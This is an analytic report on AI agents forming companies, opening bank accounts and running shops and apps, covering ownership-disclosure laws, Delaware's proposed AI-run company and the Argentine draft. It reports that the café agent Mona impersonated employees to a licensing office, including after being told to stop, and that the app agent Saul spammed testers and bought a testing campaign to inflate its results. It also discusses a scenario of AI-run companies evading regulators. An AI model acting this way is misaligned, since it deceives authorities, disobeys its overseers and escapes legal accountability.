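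The experiment also tested what affects whether sellers comply. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that sellers were less likely to comply when the customer offered to pay extra, and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. Both findings fit the idea that sellers follow their incentives. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed 2,161 requests to 1,639 firms, found, however, that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of the law. It also found that countries' official grades for their beneficial ownership laws explained less than 4% of the variation in how firms behaved, so a country's laws are a poor guide to what its sellers do.

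These figures are for offers, not completed sales, so some sellers might still have asked for a passport before handing over the company. The researchers reduced this risk by asking again whenever a reply was unclear on this point.

They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two lists of firms were different, so the decline in compliance may not be real, but the results show no improvement after a decade of new laws. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers, closed between the two rounds, but untraceable companies were no harder to buy afterward, as one would expect in a market with thousands of sellers.

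### Asking banks for an account

A company without a bank account has trouble doing business, so the same three researchers registered real companies and asked banks to open accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early version of the study, describes emails to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 formation firms. Some of the companies came from Australia and New Zealand, which banks should regard as low risk. Others came from places that are high risk for corruption or terrorism by the criteria in regulators' manuals. The researchers also varied the companies' turnover from $500,000 to $30 million.

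The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Signs of risk made little difference to their responses, although international rules require banks to examine risky customers more closely and 116 scholars who saw the design beforehand expected them to do so. Banks were somewhat more likely to refuse or not reply when the customer had a connection with Pakistan or the owner insisted on secrecy, but those that remained interested did not ask for identification more often. Turnover had no significant effect. Formation firms were even less sensitive to risk than banks, although they offered their services without identification less often when reminded of the international standard.

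In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman find that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, and conclude that the rules don't work. They suggest that banks follow fixed routines instead of assessing each customer individually.

This is less alarming when the applicant is an AI agent. Asking every customer for a passport does little to stop criminals who have one, but it still stops an AI agent, which has none. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often banks skip the passport check altogether. Some banks offered accounts by email without establishing who the owner was, but such an offer doesn't show that the bank would have opened the account.

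### The United States stops asking

In the United States, individual states register companies, and most do not ask who owns them. Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. It required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

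Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the United States stopped requiring American companies to report their beneficial owners. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, but court orders interrupted it. On March 2, 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American companies or their owners for failing to report. Later that month FinCEN exempted them under an interim rule, and a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. The only companies that may still have to report are foreign ones registered to do business in a state, and they need to name only their non-American owners.

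FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. In late October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. The lead plaintiff says in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that 99.9% of businesses are now exempt. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), the exemption stands while the case proceeds, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records.

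Banks still have to identify the owners of a company that opens an account, under a separate rule that FinCEN relaxed in February 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may now check the owners once, when the company becomes a customer. It must check again only if it learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or if it judges that the risk warrants another check.

### Britain starts checking

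Britain, by contrast, has tightened its identity checks. It had a public register of beneficial owners for years, but nobody verified the entries, and one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since November 18, 2025, directors have had to prove their identity before a new company can register. Anyone else who controls the company has 14 days after registration to do the same. Existing companies had a year to comply.

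Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that identity checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data in their first year. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements by November 11, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

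The checks have not greatly reduced the number of new companies. SME Web's *New incorporations down in 2025* reports 832,000 incorporations in 2025, an average of 208,000 a quarter, with an unusually sharp dip at the end of the year when the checks began. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK, January to March 2026* (2026) reports 204,612 in the first quarter of 2026.

Penalties have been light so far. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, in the first such cases brought by the government's Insolvency Service. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) notes that one of the three had verified his own identity but let a colleague serve without doing so. More seriously, a company cannot file its annual confirmation statement until every director has verified, and the registrar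 can start to remove a company from the register if it doesn't file.

Some directors may be unable to verify their identity. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by a private company, identified 33,675 companies in September 2026, about 1% of the active private companies it examined, that were late with this statement and had at least one director with no sign of having verified. Shareflo suspects fraud in many of these cases, but neglect would look the same in the records, and the one-year compliance period had not yet ended.

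The British check also does not prove that a director controls the company, only that the director is a real person. Someone who lends their name to a hidden owner can pass with a genuine passport. Findley and colleagues raised the same problem about banks.

### Manfred's missing human

On May 1, 2026, a small American project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed its own company. TradeBytes (2026) quotes the developer, Justice Conder, as saying that "to the company's knowledge" no agent had done this before. Manfred also had a tax number, an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Conder had built it to trade cryptocurrency, but it could not yet do so, and he expected trading to start by the end of the month. Manfred had no trading revenue at the time of the announcement, so it did not yet have a foothold.

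*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, gives the most detailed account of the steps. Manfred filled in the tax office's online application and within seconds received an Employer Identification Number, which American businesses use for tax. It then gave a bank the customer information the law requires and set up the wallet. BlockEden.xyz states that no human signed the founding documents or typed the answers.

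The same post explains why that account cannot be complete. The tax form requires a "responsible party", a natural person who has their own taxpayer number and ultimately controls the business. The bank must obtain a name, date of birth, address and government identity document for the owners of a business account. Manfred meets neither requirement. Either a human's details went on the forms, or the forms were inaccurate, or the bank made an unexplained exception. According to BlockEden.xyz, ClawBank has not settled the question and has said only that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required".

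The public evidence therefore doesn't show which steps a human took or vouched for. Most likely, Conder or another person supplied an identity and Manfred did the paperwork. If so, the achievement is real but modest, because software can now complete the forms for a company but a person is still responsible for it.

By May 2026, the Corporate Transparency Act was no longer a problem for Manfred, because more than a year earlier FinCEN had exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners. BlockEden.xyz still lists the Act among Manfred's legal problems, on the grounds that the company would have to report a human owner.

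### Meow asks for an owner

Four weeks after Manfred, the financial company Meow began offering much the same steps as a commercial service. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes an AI agent that guides a customer through forming a company in any US state, opening a bank account, issuing a card and sending a first invoice, all in one conversation.

Meow discloses the human's role in forming a company. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, explains that the customer chooses the type of company, the state and the name, identifies the beneficial owner, and verifies their identity through Plaid, an outside service. The process takes about 15 minutes, and Grasshopper Bank provides the banking services. By default the agent can't move money on its own, but the customer can allow it to send transfers and can set daily caps and limits on each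 payment.

Crawford recommends a separate limited liability company (LLC) for each agent, usually owned by a parent company. Separate companies keep the accounts simple, and a faulty or hijacked agent can reach only the money in its own company. The advice is sensible, although Meow has an interest in customers opening more accounts.

Crawford also argues that separate companies limit the owner's liability, which is worse for customers. Suppose an owner runs ten agents with $5,000 each, and one of them costs a customer $40,000. If all ten share a company, the customer can claim against $50,000 and may recover the whole loss. If each agent has its own company, the customer may recover only $5,000, unless a court decides that the companies were not really separate.

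The speed of company formation also matters for market power. An operator who needs 15 minutes per company could form 100 in 25 hours. Their bank would know who owned them, but since the federal exemption, competition officials have had no national list that would show 100 apparent rivals belonging to one person. Officials would have to suspect a connection first and then ask the banks.

### Which check binds

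In the United States, the main constraint is the bank's identity check, because the bank is the first institution that must verify a human's identity before it does business. Most states don't ask who owns a company when they register it. The tax office asks for a responsible person, but it issues a tax number within seconds, so it can't investigate much first, and the number alone doesn't allow a company to receive money. In Britain, the registry now verifies directors' identities before it forms the company.

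How much protection a bank's identity check gives depends on who is behind the agent. An agent with no human behind it should fail the check, unless a legislature creates a kind of company that needs no human owner. A criminal who uses an agent can present a passport, or recruit someone else to present one, as the owners of some Medicare suppliers have done. If an agent disobeys its owner, the bank's records show who has the authority to close the account.

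Abandoned agents are the hardest case. An owner who passed the check in 2026 might die or lose interest in 2027, and the company's payments could continue as before. Since FinCEN relaxed its rule in February, the bank doesn't have to check again until it has reason to doubt its records. Britain's annual statement at least gives the registry a regular chance to notice a problem. Neither check applies to an agent that has no company and takes payment only through a crypto wallet.

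An agent could also sell companies instead of buying one. The work consists of forms and emails, and in the United States it needs little money or permission. But entering the business would be easier than profiting from it, because a new seller would face thousands of competitors. Registries would still hold the lasting power over price and entry. The agent couldn't charge much for discretion either, because four out of five willing American sellers ask for no identification, and in Britain the registry now checks directors whatever the seller does.

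The ratings below are for the business of selling companies.

| Point | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | High: few rules on who may sell | Medium: verifying customers' identities requires authorization |
| Fragmentation | High | Probably high |
| Inelastic demand | Probably high | High, though the gain goes to the registry |
| Weak regulator | High | Medium: the checks are new and fines are small |
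| Can software do the whole job? | Almost: a human must pass the bank's check | Almost: directors must also pass the registry's check |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Not through a bank, if it follows the rules | Not through a bank, if it follows the rules |
| Who can expel a trader? | Mainly the bank | The registry and the bank |

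## Laws that would let software manage a company

Manfred, the agent that announced its own company in May 2026, probably still needed a human to deal with the tax office and the bank, but company law may not require one. Since 2014 some lawyers have argued that American statutes already allow a company with no human in control, and Delaware and Argentina have now drafted laws that would let software manage a company openly. Having its own company would help an agent establish itself, but people disagree about whether it would make the agent easier to hold accountable.

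### Companies with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern set out the basic argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member (owner). They adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, requiring it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign as a member. The company still exists and must still follow its agreement, so the program's decisions bind the company even though the law does not recognize the program as a person.

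The resignation is the weakest step because, under the model statute that Bayern analyzed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern answered that an operating agreement can override this rule, since it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. A court could reply that legislators never intended an ownerless company to last forever. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support for new kinds of legal person. The argument also fails for ordinary Delaware corporations because, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out, their directors must be human.

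Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He gave four reasons why governments would struggle to stop companies that no human controls:

- Software could control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs.
- A company can quickly move to another state or country if the rules change.
- Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't pick out the ones run by software.
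- States compete for registration fees, so a state that tightens its rules loses business to the others.

LoPucki expected companies managed by software to do best in crime, where having nobody to punish is most useful. *Human Indignity* (2018), which draws on his work, adds that one company could create another to pursue an illegal goal and then cease to exist, leaving nobody responsible.

The experiments with formation firms support LoPucki's point about ignorance, since most American sellers willing to do business asked for no identification. His point about competition is less certain. Britain's identity checks have not greatly reduced the number of new companies, but most people who register a British company probably want to do business there. Delaware has more to lose from such checks because it earns fees from companies that operate elsewhere.

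### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that by December 2025 the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had formed a group to plan a trial of agent-run companies. A draft bill from June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

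An AI agent manages each AIC and must document every action it takes. Each AIC has exactly one member, which can be a person or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member funds the AIC, owes it duties of loyalty and care, and can change the agent's structure and training. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that, so Bayern's argument would not work for an AIC. In principle, the same rule covers abandoned agents, because an owner who dies stops being the member and the company must then wind up. But somebody has to notice the death, and if the agent kept paying the $1,000 annual tax, the state would have no obvious reason to check.

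Like the owner of an ordinary LLC, the member would not owe the company's debts. Courts sometimes set that protection aside when they find that a company was merely its owner's tool. The bill would rule out that argument if the AIC had enough capital at the time. The member would still be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

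To have enough capital, an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time, own assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and hold at least that minimum in cash. The bill gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $250,000 of liabilities would need assets of more than $350,000, including at least $100,000 in cash. The bill makes insurance optional.

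This capital rule could undo the member's protection from the company's debts, because the member must add money whenever the AIC falls short and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose the same AIC has assets of $360,000 and a court orders it to pay a customer $2 million. Its liabilities rise to $2.25 million, so it needs assets of more than $2.35 million, and the customer could try to make the member supply the missing $1.99 million. Another clause protects members from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to reconcile the two. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the liability protection would work.

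### A trial with few public records

At first, AICs could exist only within a supervised trial called a regulatory sandbox. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would approve each test, normally within 30 days. The committee could exempt a company from particular state laws and licences if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole law would expire after three years unless legislators extended it.

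Only companies and other organizations could apply, and they would have to swear that they could shut down the agent. An AIC in the trial could trade only with organizations, because the bill's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. It would have to tell each counterparty who owned it, that Delaware did not endorse the test, and when the test would end. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend the test and order the AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The owner could appeal to the committee, whose decision would be final.

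Records that applicants give the state would be exempt from its freedom of information law, although officials could share them with other agencies and the committee would have to publish a final report. An AIC's public certificate names its member, which would always be another organization during the trial. A competitor or journalist could therefore find it hard to discover that one person was behind several AICs.

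The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, run the trial and set the minimum capital. She and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry, are two of the plan's main advocates. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that she wrote the proposal with Nay, the founder of the firm building the trial. A regulator who has promoted a new type of company has a reason to overlook its problems, though this does not amount to regulatory capture.

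No legislator had introduced the bill by November 19, 2026, according to Quinn. Jenkins quotes a local news report that it is expected to be introduced in 2027. The bill needs three-fifths of the votes in each chamber because it imposes a tax. It has also attracted attention in Congress. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on October 26 to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

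### Argentina and the blockchain companies

Argentina's President Javier Milei submitted a bill in May 2026 to create a category of AI-operated business, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). This "non-human corporation" could hold assets and sign contracts, and would need no shareholders. But Stanciuc explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

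The promoter takes a greater risk at the start than the owner of an AIC would. If the company signs a $500,000 lease when it is formed and then can't pay, the promoter owes the money. The liability may not extend to a debt the company takes on two years later, when the agent has been making the decisions for some time. Milei himself has acknowledged that letting AI exercise independent judgment "entails real risks", in remarks quoted by Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*

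Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already have company forms for decentralized autonomous organizations. These are groups that make decisions and handle money through programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Wyoming's 2021 law let such a group register as an LLC and leave its management to these programs, as long as someone could still update them. It also dissolved any organization that took no action for a year. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, such as releasing money after a vote, whereas an AI agent can decide for itself what to buy or whom to hire. Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal is unusual because it expressly allows AI agents to be managers.

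### Would a company make an agent accountable?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that a legal identity makes an agent's conduct visible and gives injured people someone to sue. They predict that if the United States offers no lawful form, agent-run businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. However, operators with something to hide are the least likely to apply for a supervised trial, so the trial could show how well the form works for cooperative companies but would reveal little about the others.

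Arbel and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. It is meant to resolve two questions that a court must answer when an agent causes harm: which human was behind it, and which AI did it. The second is hard to answer when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Every act of an A-corp would need a secure digital certificate, so each contract or payment could be traced to the company and its owners.

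Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives, not the certificate, to settle which agents should count as one actor. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managing agents would therefore share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs, and would avoid harm for which the company might have to pay damages. A-corps whose managing agents chose badly would eventually run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single, coherent actors that respond to fines.

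However, competition favors the companies that make money, whether or not they obey the law. If breaking a rule is profitable even after fines, an A-corp can become very coherent and break it consistently. The argument therefore depends on the state being able to collect penalties large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

Erik Hoel, a researcher at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, doubt that the state could collect them. Their December paper, summarized in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), describes a scenario in which thousands of "machine corporations", or M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the case in court, moves the assets to sister companies and registers new ones. An M-corp itself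 can at worst be fined or dissolved, because there is no person to imprison. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that an agent running a company would in effect gain the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run corporations pose no special problem of control because a state can dissolve any company it creates. But dissolving the company does not switch off the agent, which could carry on through a sister company or a crypto wallet. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by requiring applicants to be able to terminate the agent itself.

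Hoel and Aguirre describe a hypothetical scenario and only briefly address banks' identity checks, which would be a serious obstacle for an agent acting alone.

Hoel and Aguirre also warn that prosecutors would struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because the evidence might be spread over millions of pages of an agent's reasoning. Delaware's draft addresses this well by presuming that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. Other states and countries would need similar rules.

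### What a fine deters

To illustrate the disagreement about deterrence, suppose a company can make $1 million by breaking a rule, and the regulator catches one offender in ten and fines it $5 million. The expected fine is $500,000, so breaking the rule is still profitable. The fine would have to be $10 million ($1 million ÷ 0.10) to cancel out the gain.

The company also has to be able to pay the fine. If it has distributed its profits and has only $300,000 left, the regulator can collect no more than that. The expected fine then falls to $30,000, and raising the official penalty does not increase it.

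Now suppose a human manager makes the decision and would receive a $100,000 bonus from the breach. The manager faces a 5% chance of prison and thinks the sentence would be as bad as losing $4 million. The manager's expected loss is $200,000, twice the bonus, so the manager refuses even though the company would profit.

| Who decides | Gain to the decision-maker | Expected penalty | Worth breaking the rule? |
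|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent for a company that can pay in full | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| AI agent for a company with $300,000 left | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Human manager with a 5% risk of prison | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Human manager with a 1% risk of prison | $100,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

Prison deters the manager because the company can't serve the sentence on the manager's behalf or move it to a sister company. But with these numbers, the threat deters only if the chance of prison is above 2.5%. New York's carters kept their cartel through decades of prosecutions, partly because courts gave light sentences. Hoel and Aguirre are right that removing the threat of prison weakens deterrence, but the loss is large only for offenses that actually send managers to prison.

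The example also treats the agent as a pure profit-maximizer. Safety training might make it refuse to break the rule however profitable that would be, although such training is not fully reliable. An owner who orders the breach can also still go to prison, even if software manages the company. The remaining risk is harm that no human ordered or knew about.

Saving money by breaking a law would not by itself give an M-corp control of a market, because competitors could break the same law. If ignoring a safety rule cut the cost of a service from $100 to $90, the price would fall towards $90, and companies that obeyed the rule would have to leave the market. Customers would get a cheaper but more dangerous service, and no M-corp would earn a lasting rent unless the remaining companies colluded or had the same owner.

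### The proposed remedies

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They admit that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person, and Britain's identity checks have the same weakness. Even an honest supervisor might not manage the job. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a person can't oversee even one agent working at machine speed, let alone its copies. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a supervisor who works eight hours has less than three seconds to check each one.

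Their second proposal is a national registry that gives each agent an identity number, like a car's licence plate, linked to a human supervisor. The registry could be very useful to competition officials by revealing that 100 apparent rivals belonged to one person. It would partly replace the ownership information that American companies no longer have to report.

A registry of agents would not stop one person from registering a great many of them, a threat listed in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 humans behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents for each human identified, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Agents can also create copies that nobody registers, so a registry would work only if banks, platforms and customers refused to deal with unregistered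 agents. Arbel and colleagues, who also favor a registry, think voluntary adoption will not be enough.

Minimum capital requirements make it expensive to duplicate a company run by software. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but if each company had to hold $100,000 in cash, an operator would need $10 million to run 100 of them. The right amount is hard to choose. A reserve large enough to pay the $10 million fine in the earlier example would exclude almost every honest small business. It would also protect large companies from new competitors, so a rule meant to keep agents from gaining a foothold could help an established firm capture the market.

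Courts can also make owners pay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that they can already set limited liability aside when someone uses a company for fraud or injustice, but warns that legal personality for AI could give people a new way to hide. Brakel also worries that a firm could let an AI entity take risks the firm would not take itself and then allow it to fail. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm on its own. But a court can do little if nobody can find the owner, or if the owner has no money or lives abroad.

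Foreign companies are a problem for all these remedies. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those bans would not cover an M-corp, because it is legally an ordinary company. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that the Financial Action Task Force could update its anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks. This is probably the most practical way to reach a company abroad. However, banks and company formation firms have often failed to follow the existing standards, and the update would not affect an agent that takes payment only in cryptocurrency.

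The ratings below are for a business that uses Delaware's AIC, since a company law is not itself an industry. They cover the proposed trial and the possibility that Delaware later keeps the AIC without the committee.

| Point | During the trial | Without the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of entry | Low: the committee approves each test | High, unless the minimum capital is large |
| Fragmentation | Depends on the trade | Depends on the trade, but one owner could pose as many firms |
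| Inelastic demand | Depends on the trade | Depends on the trade |
| Weak regulator | Medium: broad powers, but little public scrutiny | High: no routine supervision |
| Can software do the whole job? | Almost: the owner must supply capital and be able to stop the agent | Almost: the owner must supply capital |
| Can money arrive without a named person? | Not through a bank, if it follows the rules | Not through a bank, if it follows the rules |
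| Who can expel a trader? | The Secretary of State, immediately | The Court of Chancery, if a creditor or official applies |

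## Shops and app businesses run by AI agents

Company law decides whether an agent may run a business, but the business still has to find customers. Qu and colleagues argued that an independent agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow niche. Small shops and phone apps look like good places to find such a niche, because both markets have many small sellers and launching an app costs very little. If easy entry and a fragmented market were enough for agents to establish themselves, they should do so here first.

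Several companies have tested AI-run shops and app businesses with real money since 2025. The agents had little trouble opening for business, but most cost more than they earned. Agents did better where the customers were already there.

### Vending machines in offices

For *Project Vend*, Anthropic partnered with Andon Labs to have an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The store lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

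In a second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent customer-tracking software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic, which was reporting on its own product, found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. Because the models, the tools and the number of sites all changed during the trial, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

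Offices are an easy market for vending machines because customers walk past every day and nobody has to advertise to them. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents running them chose the stock, prices and suppliers, took requests by chat message, and could pay Andon Labs to help with orders and restocking. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a machine at the Wall Street Journal went bankrupt after reporters persuaded its agent to give away the entire stock.

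In April 2026 Andon Labs said that vending machines were "too easy" for newer models, as quoted in Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. The company based this on simulations, which it found convincing enough that it did not repeat the real-world tests. Five months later, a Russian news report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), described the launch of Pion, the platform on which Andon Labs runs its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations. The company acknowledged that the projects on Pion were still losing money. These losses were for the group as a whole, and a single machine may well make a profit.

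### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, was a harder test because its customers were strangers. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in a busy part of San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers, and hired two people to work there. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

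Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reported spending of about $13,000 in the shop's first few weeks. By mid-September the shop's $100,000 in funds had fallen to $60,000, an average loss of about $8,000 a month, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. On December 2, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* showed a tablet in the shop displaying an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the money left, losses have grown to roughly $13,000 a month and the shop has about two months of funds left. If it is total sales since April, the shop has taken in about $3,400 a month, which would hardly pay one full-time clerk in San Francisco.

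Much of the trouble came from the choice of goods. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no sign and no price tags, whose stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. When an IEEE Spectrum reporter spoke to the clerk about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

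Andon Labs deliberately made some things harder for the shop. Customers have to pick up a telephone and buy from Luna even when a clerk is standing in front of them. The shop could run without this rule, but Sources reports that Andon Labs wants people to experience buying from an AI. Andon Labs earns most of its money by testing models for AI companies, so it can tolerate losses that would close an ordinary gift shop. A human manager with the same rules might have lost money too, and there was no human-managed shop to compare it with.

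The shop also depends heavily on people. Andon Labs' founders provided the lease and the bank account. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. In photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a stray coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. The clerk still thought Luna was a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

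Luna took months to correct a more serious failure. One employee kept arriving late, which left the shop closed for hours, a problem most shopkeepers would notice within days. Luna had written a staff handbook that covered lateness, but the handbook was no longer in its memory. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna dismissed the employee in August only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the rules.

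At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, and did so again under another name after being told to stop, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Andon Labs formally employs the café's staff and says that the café is not a commercial venture, so its losses are better evidence of an agent's mistakes than of whether an AI-run café could survive. But a business that misleads a licensing office risks losing the permission it needs to operate.

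### Twenty-four hours with an app

An app needs no lease, shelves or clerk, so running one avoids most of the work that Luna could not do. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app, GutCheck. The company gave Saul a dedicated computer, an email address, unlimited use of the model, $250 in a bank account and a $100 payment card. Saul's instruction was to grow the business "as much as possible, now".

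| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $350.00 | $250.50 |
| Users | 61 | 66 |
| New revenue | – | $0 |

Saul began sensibly by reviewing the cash, users and subscriptions, finding parts of the app that needed improvement, and making several useful changes to the code. It then concluded that the app needed customers more than further engineering, and spent most of the day looking for a way to reach them.

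Saul found very few. Limits on its use of a web browser kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products. Login errors stopped it from buying ads from Apple and Meta. The founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome gave it permission to post about the app, but the forum's check for automated visitors blocked it, so the founder agreed to post the message himself. This was the closest Saul came to ordinary marketing, and it worked only because the founder was willing to help.

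As the deadline approached, Saul's methods got worse. It spammed people who had tested the app. It changed the price six times in 12 hours, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. It also arranged a $99.50 campaign with a testing service to bring in 50 testers, and gave them a reason to pay for the app. Those payments, which did not arrive, would only have returned the company's own money.

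Some of the problems were outside the model's control. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and Bottleneck Labs acknowledges that it had not tested the system properly. Saul lost another three hours to a computer crash, although it could have prevented the crash by noticing that the browser had used up the memory. One day is also very little time to attract users to an app, and such a short deadline creates an incentive to make the numbers look better by midnight. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what this agent could earn in six months, though it is good evidence of how the agent behaved under pressure.

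### What the day cost

Saul's cash fell by $99.50, the price of the testing campaign, but Bottleneck Labs' headline gives the loss as $447. The other $347.50 did not come out of Saul's balance and was most likely the bill for running the model.

A bill of $347.50 is plausible given how much text the model processed. Saul's run used 320.7 million prompt tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list price of $5 per million, as reported by the software developer Simon Willison, those tokens would cost $1,603.50. But an agent sends mostly the same text back to the model at every step, and AI companies usually charge much less for repeated text. The bill works out at about $1.08 per million tokens, which is reasonable if most of the text was repeated.

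On that reading, the break-even condition looks like this for one day:

Revenue ≥ $347.50 (model) + $99.50 (campaign) = $447

If every new customer had bought the $4.99 yearly plan and the app store had kept 15%, leaving $4.24 per sale, Saul would have needed 106 new subscribers a day to cover its costs. It gained five users, none of whom paid.

| Costs counted | Cost per day | New subscribers needed per day |
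|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | $99.50 | 24 |
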